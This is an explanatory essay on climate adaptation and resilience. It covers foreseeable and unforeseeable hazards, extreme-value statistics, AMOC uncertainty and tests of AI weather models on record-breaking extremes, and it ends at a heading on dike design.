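# Climate adaptation and resilience: planning for foreseeable and unforeseeable problems

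## What do adaptation and resilience mean, and where does the distinction come from?

Climate adaptation is the adjustment of people and places to a changing climate. Climate resilience is their capacity to take damage from it and carry on. If oceanographers expect the sea at a coastal town to rise by half a metre before 2070, for example, the town can build a wall tall enough for that rise plus a bad storm. This is the most familiar form of adaptation, in which people forecast a change and design for it. But a storm may break the wall anyway. The town's resilience then depends on whether residents heard a warning, whether the hospital has power and whether families can afford to rebuild, and very little of that depends on how good the sea-level forecast was.

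Governments and aid agencies want both adaptation and resilience, and often use the two words together without saying which they mean. Some researchers use "adaptation" for changes that people can foresee and "resilience" for those they cannot. The practical reason for this distinction is that an engineer working from a forecast needs a number, such as a water level or a peak temperature, while people preparing for an event that nobody has forecast have no such number and need another way to decide what to build, store or practise. Official usage does not follow this distinction.

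### The official definitions

The standard definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. *Annex I* (2023), the glossary to the IPCC's most recent Synthesis Report, defines adaptation in human systems as the process of "adjustment to actual or expected climate and its effects", with the aim of limiting harm or exploiting opportunities. Because the definition includes actual climate, a farmer who changes crops after three bad summers that no forecaster predicted is adapting. *Annex II* (2022), a longer glossary to the IPCC's volume on climate impacts, calls this autonomous adaptation, in which people respond to the climate they have experienced without any explicit plan for climate change.

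Both glossaries define resilience as the capacity of social, economic and ecological systems to cope with "a hazardous event, trend or disturbance" by responding or reorganising in ways that keep their essential function, identity and structure. Because it includes trends, the definition covers foreseeable problems as well as surprises. Slow sea-level rise is about as foreseeable as anything in climate science, and a community that copes with it counts as resilient.

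So the official meaning of adaptation covers unforeseen events, and the official meaning of resilience covers foreseen ones. The two ideas also overlap because resilience can be the purpose of adaptation. The IPCC defines ecosystem-based adaptation as the management of ecosystems to increase resilience and reduce vulnerability, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 makes strengthening resilience part of its goal on adaptation. The IPCC acknowledges the overlap in the *Summary for Policymakers* for its 2022 volume, which describes adaptation, resilience and several related concepts as "alternative, overlapping, complementary" ways into the research.

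Other writers draw the distinction differently. Sara Mehryar of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics treats adaptation as a process or action and resilience as a capacity. On her account, adaptation can be reactive or proactive, while resilience includes the ability to anticipate shocks and is associated with long-term planning. This is nearly the reverse of the rule about predictability. She also describes a usage in which resilience has three layers (coping, adapting and transforming) and adaptation is the middle one. Readers of a policy document therefore can't tell from either word alone whether the author had a forecast in mind.

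### Holling's two kinds of resilience

The association between resilience and the unexpected comes from ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) argued that ecologists had inherited from physics and engineering a habit of asking how constant a system is. That question is useful for a device designed for a narrow range of "predictable external conditions", where the engineer's job is to correct small departures from a target. But a lake or a forest is always being "confronted by the unexpected", so how constant it is matters much less than whether it will persist.

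Holling worked the idea out with two interacting populations, such as a predator and its prey. The state of the pair at any moment can be drawn as a point on a plane, with the size of one population on each axis. In most of the older models, the starting point made no difference to the outcome. Either the populations always settled towards an equilibrium or a steady cycle, or they always swung more and more widely until one died out. Holling and a co-worker simulated a more realistic case, in which the prey could not breed below a minimum density. The populations returned to equilibrium if they started inside a certain region of the plane, which Holling named a domain of attraction. If they started outside it, the prey went extinct. The populations can therefore recover from a disturbance that leaves them inside the domain, but a slightly larger one can drive them to extinction. An observer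 who has only seen small fluctuations around the equilibrium may not know how far away the boundary is.

Most of the paper's field evidence comes from lakes. A small crater lake in Italy stayed poor in nutrients for well over a thousand years while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. In about 171 BC, Roman engineers built the Via Cassia past it, which altered the drainage slightly, and the lake shifted to a nutrient-rich state. In the Great Lakes of North America, fishing fleets took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish over long periods before the stocks suddenly collapsed, and the fish did not recover when the fleets fished less. Holling acknowledged that slow growth would partly explain this pattern in sturgeon, and that the cases of nutrient pollution had no controls. These histories make it plausible that real ecosystems have such boundaries, but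 they do not provide a general method for finding one before crossing it.

Twenty-three years later Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, named the two outlooks and gave each a measure. Engineering resilience is a system's resistance to disturbance and the speed at which it returns to its one steady state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance it can absorb before different variables and processes control its behaviour. If the system is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, engineering resilience concerns how fast the ball rolls back after a push, and ecological resilience concerns how hard a push would send it over the ridge into the next valley. Holling linked engineering resilience with "fail-safe" design, which aims to prevent failure, and ecological resilience with "safe-fail" design, which aims to make failure survivable.

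A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Herds of wild grazers used to feed on the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa in intense bursts. Heavy grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that withstand drought, and the quiet intervals favoured more productive grasses that do not, so both survived. Ranchers then replaced the herds with cattle kept at a steady, moderate density. The productive grasses took over and the land yielded more, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the land into woody scrub. Until that drought came, a rancher who checked only whether production was steady would have found nothing wrong.

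For the flooded town, engineering resilience is roughly the number of days until power returns and schools reopen. Ecological resilience is the largest flood the town could go through and still be recognisably the same place, with most of its people and livelihoods. Politicians who talk of "bouncing back" usually mean engineering resilience. The IPCC's wording about function, identity and structure is closer to the ecological meaning.

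Holling contrasted two ways of looking at a system, neither of which was adaptation. People applied the idea of resilience to human affairs later. Brian Lindseth notes in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* that the word has spread into fields such as public health preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, where it names a standard that systems ought to meet. That use is very different from a description of fish and grasses. Unlike them, a town has budgets and elections, and its residents can sometimes foresee a boundary and avoid crossing it.

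### How adaptation came to stand for the foreseen

The clearest link between Holling's ecology and climate policy is *Adaptation to Environmental Change* (Nelson, Adger and Brown, 2007), a review comparing two bodies of research that had developed with little contact. Adaptation researchers drew mostly on the social sciences, especially earlier studies of hazards and disasters, and studied how particular people respond to particular risks. They could judge an adaptation by measuring the risk before and after it. Resilience researchers, whose field came out of ecology, studied whole systems and assumed that change would come but that they could not always predict its type or size.

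They proposed placing adaptation within the wider resilience framework. A system's characteristics, including its resilience, determine how its people can adapt. Their adaptation produces a level of "adaptedness", meaning how well the system suits its present surroundings and the goals of those who depend on it. A system can be highly adapted in this sense and still be unable to cope with anything new. The work therefore includes designing for predictable risks and also preparing for surprises, which the adaptation research of the time had mostly left out.

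This review is probably the best scholarly support for distinguishing the two terms by predictability, but the support is uneven. In the short definition in the margin, adaptation maintains the capacity to deal with "current or future predicted change", while the fuller definition in the main text omits "predicted" and covers future change or perturbations in general. The cases also mix reaction with anticipation. In the Okanagan Basin in British Columbia, water managers introduced metering and merged separate utilities both in response to a drought of several years and because models of supply and demand and scenarios of the future climate indicated shortages.

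The review also gives a reason not to treat resilience as good in itself. Show Low, in northern Arizona, had lived off crops and livestock for decades, and its council had supported that economy by limiting growth. As farming became harder to sustain, the council reversed its policy and began to promote tourism and services. Nelson and colleagues argue that people had to overcome the resilience of the old arrangement to make this change. The IPCC's glossaries similarly describe resilience as a positive attribute when it preserves the capacity to adapt, learn or transform. A poor district that returns to the same poverty on the same flood plain after every flood is resilient, but few of its residents would choose that kind of resilience.

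### Specified and general resilience

The word "resilience" does not specify which part of a system is resilient, or to which shocks. Folke and colleagues (2010), in *Resilience Thinking*, therefore distinguished two kinds. Specified resilience is the resilience of a particular part of a system to one or more identified kinds of shock. General resilience is the resilience of all parts of a system to all kinds of shock, including novel ones. A hospital that moves its generators from the basement to the roof gains specified resilience because its power supply is better protected from flooding. If it also keeps spare money and trains staff to do one another's jobs, it adds to its general resilience, because these measures would help in a flood, an epidemic or a cyberattack, and perhaps in a crisis that its managers have never imagined.

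Separating specified resilience from general resilience settles much of the disagreement over vocabulary. Moving the generators is both specified resilience and adaptation to a foreseen flood. The distinction that matters for planning is therefore between general resilience and measures designed for a named threat.

Specified resilience is also far easier to check. An engineer can calculate, for example, whether water will reach the roof. Nelson and colleagues describe an attempt to measure the resilience of two real systems by how much disturbance each could absorb. They doubt how widely the approach applies, because the researchers had to define both the state of the system and the type of disturbance very exactly. General resilience has no such exact measure, so researchers mostly infer it from conditions that seem to have helped in past crises, which is weaker evidence than a direct test.

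### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and return period

Planners who work from forecasts break risk into three components. A hazard is a physical event or trend that may cause harm, such as a storm surge. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings or ecosystems where a hazard could harm them. Vulnerability is how prone they are to harm, which includes a lack of capacity to cope. The IPCC treats climate risk as the result of all three interacting, and adds that each is uncertain and can change over time. In the coastal town, the wall keeps most surges away from the houses. Moving a street inland reduces exposure. Raised wiring, a warning siren and insurance all reduce vulnerability, and some of them would still help if the wall failed.

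Engineers usually describe the size of a hazard by its return period, the average interval between events of at least a given size. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any one year. The name misleads people into thinking that such floods keep a timetable, or that a town which had one last year is safe for the next ninety-nine. If the yearly chance is p and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is

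1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

since (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of escaping every year in a row. Over 30 years, about the length of a mortgage, a 1% yearly chance gives 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. A household behind a wall built for the 100-year flood thus has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing water above the design level, the size of event the wall can withstand, before it has paid off the house.

If climate change triples the yearly chance to 3% at the start of the period, the same flood becomes a 33-year flood, and the chance of at least one such flood over 30 years is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. If the yearly chance instead climbs evenly from 1% to 3% over the period, the result is about 45%. The risk rises even though the wall stays the same height, because engineers estimate the "100-year" flood from past records, and that estimate holds only while the future resembles them.

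### Three grades of ignorance

In the calculation above someone knew p. Often nobody does, and "unforeseeable" can mean quite different things.

With a known risk, people can list the possible outcomes and broadly agree on their probabilities. A river flood next year is close to a known risk if hydrologists have a century of gauge readings and the catchment has not changed much. A planner can then compare the cost of a higher flood wall with the average damage it would prevent.

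Under deep uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but cannot agree on the probabilities. Antarctic ice is the usual climate example. Glaciologists can describe how parts of the ice sheet might retreat quickly and raise the sea much faster than most projections suggest, but they disagree about how likely this is within the century. The IPCC also applies the term where experts or stakeholders cannot agree on the right model of the system or on how to value the outcomes. If one group of experts puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1% and another at 3%, the 30-year chance is either 26% or 60%. Averaging them to 43% assumes that the two groups are equally likely to be right, but how much to trust each group may also be in dispute.

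Unawareness means that some possible outcomes are on nobody's list. Examples, such as the ozone hole, have to come from the past, because naming a possible surprise puts it on the list. From 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would gradually thin the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling drastically every spring. The cause turned out to be reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, and the models of the time had left those reactions out. The ozone loss later shifted the winds over the Southern Ocean, a change in climate that no planner in 1974 could have considered, even as an unlikely outcome.

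A familiar hazard can also have consequences that nobody anticipated. Nelson and colleagues cite Robert Kates and William Clark's distinction between surprise at an event and surprise at its consequences. A storm of ordinary size may flood one substation, which stops the pumps, which closes the hospital. Even with a good forecast of the storm, nobody would have had a forecast of that damage. The IPCC calls such chains cascading impacts and associates them more with the degree of vulnerability than with the size of the hazard.

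### Using the two words

From here on, "adaptation" means mainly measures that people design for a change they can foresee, and "resilience" means the capacity to absorb a shock, reorganise and keep essential functions. Resilience is "specified" when the shock is named and "general" when it is not. These definitions are narrower than the IPCC's, and much of what governments call adaptation would count as resilience here.

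The scheme's weakness is that foreseeability comes in degrees. Nelson and colleagues give the example of drought. People in a region with a history of dry years expect drought but don't know which year will bring it, and many societies have adapted to that. A warming climate may then make droughts more frequent or more severe than any those societies have learned to cope with, as projections suggest for northeast Brazil. People can foresee such a drought but not its timing, and its severity may be unprecedented, so it is hard to classify as foreseeable or unforeseeable. Measures are just as hard to classify. Engineers make a wall higher to allow for what they cannot calculate, and a siren installed for hurricanes will also warn a town of a chemical leak.

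The objection is correct, so hazards and measures can't all be sorted into two categories. But measures still differ in how much their value depends on the forecast being right. A cash reserve hardly depends on the forecast at all, while the sea wall depends on it a great deal, since an error of half a metre could leave the town flooded or the money wasted. Most measures lie somewhere in between, and where they lie can differ from one person to the next, because a flood that hydrologists mapped ten years ago is still a surprise to a family who bought a house behind the wall and never saw the map.

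## How much of what climate change will bring can be foreseen?

Some effects of climate change are much easier to foresee than others. Climate scientists can forecast averages over the whole planet and over decades far better than the weather in one town in one week. They can also forecast physical effects better than anyone can forecast how farmers, markets and governments will react. Most of what planners need to know falls between these extremes.

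### From average warming to its knock-on effects

Average warming is the most predictable effect. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025, compared with 1850–1900, and was adding 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. At the central rate, warming would rise the remaining 0.13°C to 1.5°C in a little under five years. Across the range, it would take between three and six and a half years. Earth System Science Data, the journal that published the estimate, estimates that warming will reach 1.5°C in about four years.

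Further ahead, much of the uncertainty is about how much people will emit. The IPCC's 2021 assessment projected 1.8°C of warming for the last two decades of the century if emissions fall quickly, 2.7°C on an intermediate path and 4.4°C if they climb steeply. On the intermediate path alone, the range is 2.1 to 3.5°C, mainly because scientists don't know exactly how strongly clouds and other feedbacks will amplify the warming.

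Sea level is much more predictable up to 2050 than afterwards. The ocean and the ice sheets respond slowly, so emissions cuts made now have little effect on the rise before mid-century. For 2050, the IPCC's central estimates run from 18 cm above the 1995–2014 average on its lowest emissions path to 23 cm on its highest, and the likely ranges together cover 15 to 29 cm. For 2100, the likely ranges cover 28 cm to just over a metre. On the highest path the IPCC would not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because so little is known about how fast the ice sheets could retreat. An engineer designing a sea wall therefore faces a spread of 14 cm if it has to last until 2050 and about 1.7 metres if it has to last until 2100. Where the land is sinking, the design has to allow for that as well.

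Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and the IPCC expects the heaviest downpours to intensify at about that rate. On the intermediate emissions path, it projects 1.5 to 8% more rain and snow over the world's land by late in the century. But a region's total rainfall also depends on where the winds carry the moisture, which climate models project differently. For some regions, some models project more rainfall and others less, so a reservoir manager there has to plan for both.

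Scientists can forecast how the odds of a local extreme will change, but not when one will occur. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences between two starting states grow until, after about two weeks, they have led to quite different weather. A climate scientist can tell a district that record heat is becoming more likely, and roughly by how much, but not which summer will bring it. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that hot records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate, and that climate models project new records will beat the old ones by larger margins.

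Tipping points are harder still to foresee. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. Its collapse could bring harsher winters to northern Europe, drought to the Sahel and South Asia and higher seas to North America, according to the German broadcaster DW. On the intermediate emissions path, climate models project that the AMOC will weaken by 32% by 2100, plus or minus 37 percentage points, a range that includes a slight strengthening. In April 2026, Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to the models that best match ocean observations and estimated a weakening of 51%, plus or minus 8 points. A year earlier, Bonan and colleagues had also used observations to narrow the range, but their estimate of 18 to 43% across all emissions paths barely touches the later one. The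 climate scientist David Armstrong McKay compares these results in climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026).

Even if the circulation weakened by half, it would not have collapsed, which researchers generally define as a drop of about 80% from the recent level. It could decline steadily to that point, or it could pass a tipping point after which a self-amplifying feedback would shut it down even if warming stopped. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs that continue beyond 2100 and estimated that about 25% of models eventually collapse on a low emissions path, 37% on an intermediate one and 70% on a high one. In these simulations the tipping point typically comes within the next few decades, according to PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where one of the team works. Armstrong McKay warns that these percentages can't be read directly as real-world probabilities, because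 they are shares of models, which leave out important processes. Philip Holden of the Open University and colleagues did try to estimate a real-world probability, and put the chance that collapse is already unavoidable at 10 to 23%, depending on how much meltwater is running off Greenland, as Thorsson (2026) reported in *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests*. Because the odds are still in dispute, this is a clear case of deep uncertainty.

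The knock-on effects of climate change through food, trade and politics are the least predictable. In 2010 a heatwave and drought cut Russia's grain harvest by more than a third. Russia banned wheat exports that August, and by early 2011 world wheat prices had roughly doubled. Egypt, the largest importer, had a revolution in January 2011, though scholars still dispute whether the price of bread had much to do with it. Even a perfect forecast of the heat would not have predicted the export ban, let alone the revolution.

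The IPCC's 2022 volume on impacts projected that climate change would put between 8 million and 80 million more people at risk of hunger by mid-century. The range comes from different assumptions about poverty, population and trade, with the same strength of greenhouse warming at both ends.

### How statisticians extrapolate from records

A planner who needs a number for a local extreme has usually taken it from past measurements. Extreme value statistics, which engineers adopted soon after statisticians developed them around the 1950s, estimate events rarer than any on record. For heat, a statistician takes the hottest day of each year at a weather station, fits a curve to those yearly maxima and extends the curve beyond the data. The usual curve is the generalised extreme value distribution. It gives the chance that a year's maximum stays at or below a temperature x as

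F(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The location μ marks where the yearly maxima cluster, and the scale σ measures their spread. The shape ξ controls how quickly the chance of higher values fades. If ξ is positive, the distribution has no upper limit, so there is always some chance of a larger event. A negative ξ, which is common for heat, means the yearly maxima cannot exceed μ − σ/ξ.

Suppose the fit for a town gives a location of 35°C, a scale of 2 and a shape of −0.25. The fitted maximum is 35 + 2/0.25, or 43°C. The 100-year temperature is 40.5°C, the 1,000-year temperature 41.6°C and the 10,000-year temperature 42.2°C. Under the fitted curve, a day of 44°C has a probability of exactly zero, so a hospital manager who trusted the curve would see no reason to prepare for one.

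But the shape is hard to estimate, because the estimate depends heavily on the few hottest years. If the true shape were −0.15, the maximum would be 48.3°C, while the 100-year temperature would rise only from 40.5 to 41.6°C. Fifty years of measurements can hardly distinguish these two curves, since they differ mostly at temperatures for which there are no data. Yet on the second curve, a 44°C day would occur about once every 1,800 years on average.

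If warming raises the location by 2°C and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged, the maximum rises to 45°C, and a 44°C day goes from impossible to about once in 4,100 years. Statisticians can allow for this by letting the location rise with global temperature. This is harder when the mechanism behind the extremes changes, such as when soil dries out and no longer cools the air by evaporation. Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*, warn that records of only a few decades can lead to systematic underestimates and make unprecedented weather look impossible.

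Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues (2012) point out in *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* that flood damages, wildfire sizes and earthquake magnitudes have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which very large events are much more likely than on a bell curve. The next record event may therefore be far bigger than the largest so far.

### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

Temperature measurements in Lytton, a village in British Columbia, began in 1917, and the highest before 2021 was 44.4°C, in 1941. In late June 2021 the temperature there reached 49.6°C. This broke the record by 5.2°C, when village records are usually broken by a fraction of a degree. A day later a wildfire destroyed most of the village. Across the region the heat strained hospitals and killed more than 850 people.

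Sjoukje Philip and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast of the US and Canada in June 2021*, fitted extreme value curves to the area's earlier temperatures. Even after they allowed for warming, the 2021 heat was above the curves' upper limit. When they included 2021 in the fit, they estimated that the heatwave was roughly a 1,000-year event in the current climate, with a very wide margin of error. A standard method, correctly applied in 2020, would therefore have given a heatwave this hot a probability of zero.

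Weather services did forecast the heat several days ahead, and they issued warnings. The warnings came too late to change the design of the region's houses, many of which had no air conditioning, but early enough to open cooling centres and call in extra ambulance crews. Whether an event counts as foreseeable therefore depends on how much notice a decision needs.

### Looking beyond the measured record

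Kelder and colleagues review several ways of finding out what weather is possible before it happens. The simplest is to look further into the past. In Durham, in north-east England, June 2023 was the hottest June since 1940, but June 1826 and June 1846 were at least 1°C hotter. In Oxford, September 1774 remains the wettest month on record, with about 15% more rain than any month since. Other rain gauges, diaries and accounts of severe flooding along the Thames support this figure, even though it looks like an error. The river Ahr in Germany, which flooded disastrously in 2021, had also flooded severely in 1804 and 1910.

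Tree rings, ice cores and sediments provide climate records from before instrumental measurements began. Researchers have used tree rings to reconstruct 850 years of drought in north-west China, according to the University of Reading's *How to stop being surprised by extreme weather* (2025). These records work best for droughts and for seasonal temperatures over large areas. They provide little information about weather lasting only a few hours, and they're least reliable for extremes because scientists calibrate them mostly on ordinary years. Past events may also have happened in a cooler climate and a different landscape, so they show what has been possible but don't set an upper limit on what could happen now.

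A storyline starts from a real event and changes its circumstances. A modeller might rerun a past heatwave with a warmer ocean and more carbon dioxide, or ask what the rain that flooded Germany in 2021 would have done had it fallen on the Netherlands. The method shows what is physically plausible, but not how likely it is. Kelder and colleagues regard this as a strength for communication, because people react more readily to a memorable event than to a table of probabilities. But an insurer can't set a premium from a storyline, and a planner who studies one may overlook other equally plausible events.

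In ensemble boosting, researchers find the most extreme events in a long climate simulation and restart the model shortly before each one, with tiny changes to the starting state. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the reruns diverge, and some produce a worse event. This takes far less computing than waiting for such an event to occur by chance. Teams have applied the method to multi-year droughts, heavy rain and very cold winters. It is still unclear whether it suits small, fast-developing storms.

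Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, search for dangerous weather more directly. They took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would turn it west into the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm was more intense than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower.

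Old forecasts are another source of weather that never happened. Forecasting centres start each forecast many times from slightly different conditions, and the real atmosphere follows at most one of the results. If the model is realistic, the others describe weather that could have happened. Researchers use archives of these runs to study extremes, a method called UNSEEN ("UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles"). Forty runs for each of 35 winters, for example, give 1,400 winters to study instead of 35. In *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, Vikki Thompson and colleagues (2017) used the method to estimate a 7% chance each winter that south-east England would break its record for monthly rainfall. Unlike a storyline, UNSEEN gives a probability. However, the model's errors carry over into the results, and the runs sample only the ocean conditions of recent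 decades and can't represent a future climate. For the future, researchers use large ensembles of climate models, which usually have lower resolution.

Kelder and colleagues applied four lines of evidence to extreme heat in Eindhoven, in the south of the Netherlands. The weather station there recorded 40.4°C on 25 July 2019, when the country passed 40°C for the first time. Statistical analysis of the station's measurements since 1951 showed a strong upward trend in the temperature of the hottest day of the year. In reconstructions from natural archives and documents, 1540 had the most anomalous summer in five centuries. In a storyline that placed the 2019 heatwave in a world 2°C warmer, temperatures reached up to 45°C. Climate model projections gave 48°C near the end of the century on a very high emissions path, which the team thinks is probably an underestimate.

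These four results are estimates of different things. The evidence for 1540 covers a whole summer, so it doesn't give a maximum for one day. The 48°C figure assumes emissions well above the intermediate path, which Armstrong McKay describes as the one the world is following most closely. Even so, a hospital manager in Eindhoven now has good reason to check what would happen to the building at 45°C, a check that the measured record alone would not have suggested.

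### Can AI weather models forecast beyond their training data?

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric motion. They are fast and on average very accurate, but there is reason to doubt them when the weather is unlike anything they have learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or stronger, and then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms. The model predicted the storms' tracks about as well as a version trained on all the data, but its storms barely grew stronger than those in its training data. When a forecast started with an already powerful storm, the model predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster relying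 on the model would have had no sign of the error. When the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast some of the Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on every local record for heat, cold and wind set over land in 2020. The physics-based model forecast the records better, although the AI models mostly did better on ordinary days. The more a record exceeded the old one, the more the AI models underestimated it, almost in proportion. Zhang and colleagues noted in a May 2026 presentation that the AI models had also done worse on the 2021 heatwave. The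 team concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The AI models in Zhang's comparison produce a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If Thursday is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, the best such forecast is 39°C, which will look too low whenever the temperature reaches 42°C. That would happen even if the model simulated heatwaves perfectly. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, from June 2026, supports this reading. It covers the same three AI models, and after a statistical adjustment that makes all the forecasts comparable, two of the three were usually more informative about extremes than the physics-based model.

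A fairer test uses ensembles, which produce dozens of forecasts and so give a probability for each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts for 2022 made up to five days ahead. Between 39 and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google. The gap was smaller when forecasts were checked against weather station readings, at 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble and 50 to 52% for the AI ensembles. The comparison also depends on which reconstruction of past weather researchers treat as the truth. The two standard reconstructions contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records for 2022, but only 317,000 appear in both.

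Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles forecast heat and cold in 2022 better than the physics-based ensemble, with mixed results for wind. Their hardest test counted only heat that beat the old record by more than twice the normal year-to-year variation. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 55 to 62% better on this test, mostly because they gave fewer false alarms. But only 28 cases met this threshold, and on those cases WeatherNext 2 did worse than the physics-based ensemble.

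*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 tropical cyclones compared from 2025. The model still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

Zhang's results therefore don't show that AI models fail beyond the record, and AI ensembles now forecast record heat better than the leading physics-based ensemble did in 2022. The newer results don't refute Sun's experiment either, because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data. For example, London's first 40°C day, in 2022, wouldn't have been new to Madrid. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), whether a model that learns only from data can generate an event worse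 than any in its training data is still an open question. All these forecasts also look only days ahead, so they can improve warnings, but engineers can't use them to decide how high to build.

### Kinds of surprise

In *The Typology of Surprises in Technology, Institutions, and Development*, Harvey Brooks (1986) described three kinds of surprise. The first is a sudden event, such as the oil shock of 1973. The second is a break in a long-term trend, such as the combination of stagnation and inflation in rich countries in the 1970s. The third is new information that suddenly becomes politically important, such as the link between chlorofluorocarbons and damage to the ozone layer. That damage may have been under way for years before people learned of it. The Lytton heatwave was a sudden event, and an abrupt slowdown of the Atlantic circulation would be a break in a trend.

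In *Environmental Surprise*, Robert Kates and William Clark (1996) distinguished surprise at an event from surprise at its consequences. Many disasters involve both. Carpenter and colleagues describe how the Japanese earthquake of 2011 sent a 14-metre tsunami over sea walls designed for 5.7 metres. The size of the wave was one surprise. Another was the loss of backup power at nuclear plants, which happened because the diesel generators had been placed on the assumption that the walls would hold. Sometimes the size of the consequences remains in dispute. Kelder and colleagues attribute more than 4,600 deaths in Puerto Rico to the hurricanes of 2017, mostly through failures of health care and other essential services, while the official toll for the deadlier of the two storms is just under 3,000.

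In *Imaginable Surprise in Global Change Science* (1998), Stephen Schneider, B. L. Turner and Holly Morehouse Garriga argued that few surprising events surprise everyone. They defined an imaginable surprise as a plausible event that departs from what a particular community expects. For example, someone who has read the Oxford rainfall records knows that a month can be 15% wetter than any in living memory, but the people who manage the local drains may not.

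### Does better science make more events foreseeable?

Schneider and colleagues also asked why ignorance persists. Ordinary research can reduce some of it, for example through the methods that Kelder and colleagues review. But research more often identifies a possible event than establishes an agreed probability for it. In 1987 the geochemist Wallace Broecker warned of "unpleasant surprises in the greenhouse", including a sudden change in ocean circulation. Nearly forty years later, specialists all recognise that the Atlantic circulation could collapse, but they still disagree about how likely this is. In the terms used earlier, the collapse has moved from unawareness to deep uncertainty, and it may stay there for some time. Planners can still test a design against an event without knowing its probability.

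Research can also make a forecast less certain. As glaciologists identified more ways an ice sheet might break up, they found reasons to take larger rises in sea level seriously, and the upper end of the range for 2100 became harder to determine. The older, narrower range was easier to plan with but left those possibilities out.

Other uncertainty comes from the nature of the climate system. Better models may extend useful weather forecasts by a few days, but no research will predict the date of a heatwave in 2060. Research can improve estimates of how often such heat will come and how bad it could be. Engineers can use these estimates to design a building, though they aren't enough to schedule an evacuation.

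The remaining obstacle that Schneider and colleagues describe is people's unwillingness to accept what others already know. In October 2021, forecasters in Nepal warned of floods after the usual end of the monsoon. Anecdotal evidence suggests that many people did not believe a flood could come so late in the year, and more than 120 died. Better forecasts alone would have done little to help people who did not believe this one. Kelder and colleagues suggest that warnings of unprecedented weather should use special wording or refer to similar past events. They include warnings in a broader scheme of reactive, incremental and transformative adaptation.

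Human decisions may be the hardest part to foresee because people, unlike storms, respond to forecasts. When an agricultural agency predicts a poor wheat harvest, traders may buy early and governments may restrict exports, raising prices before the crop has failed. If importing countries respond by building up stocks, the same forecast may instead prevent a crisis.

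## How do planners adapt to a change they can forecast?

Planners usually choose a climate scenario, estimate the local hazard it would produce, set a design level, compare the cost of meeting that level with the damage it would avoid, and build. Critics call this "predict and provide" because every later step depends on the initial prediction.

### From a scenario to a structure

A scenario is an assumption about future emissions, such as the IPCC's intermediate path. Planners pair it with a date that suits the life of the structure, so a road drain that will last 30 years needs an earlier date than a sea wall that will last 80. Some governments prescribe a scenario, while others let the planner choose.

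Translating the scenario into a local hazard is harder, because global climate models divide the world into squares that are often 100 km wide, while a drainage engineer needs the rainfall in one town over a few hours. The US Geological Survey did this for 242 rain gauges in *Development of Projected Depth-Duration-Frequency Curves for Precipitation in Florida, 2020–59 and 2050–89* (2025). It took six sets of projections that modellers had already refined to a local scale, compared the extreme rainfall simulated for 1966–2005 with that for two future periods, and expressed the change at each gauge as a ratio, called a change factor. If a town's 25-year storm now brings 200 mm of rain in a day and the factor is 1.15, the engineer designs for 230 mm. Using a ratio removes some of the models' error, since a model that is 10% too wet in both periods still gives the right factor.

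The design level is usually a return period, and it depends on what failure would cost. A street drain may only need to handle the 10-year storm. After a disastrous flood in 1953, Dutch analysts treated the fourth step, the comparison of costs, as a mathematical problem and arrived at levels between the 1,250-year and the 10,000-year flood for the country's dikes.

### Van Dantzig's rule for the height of a dike

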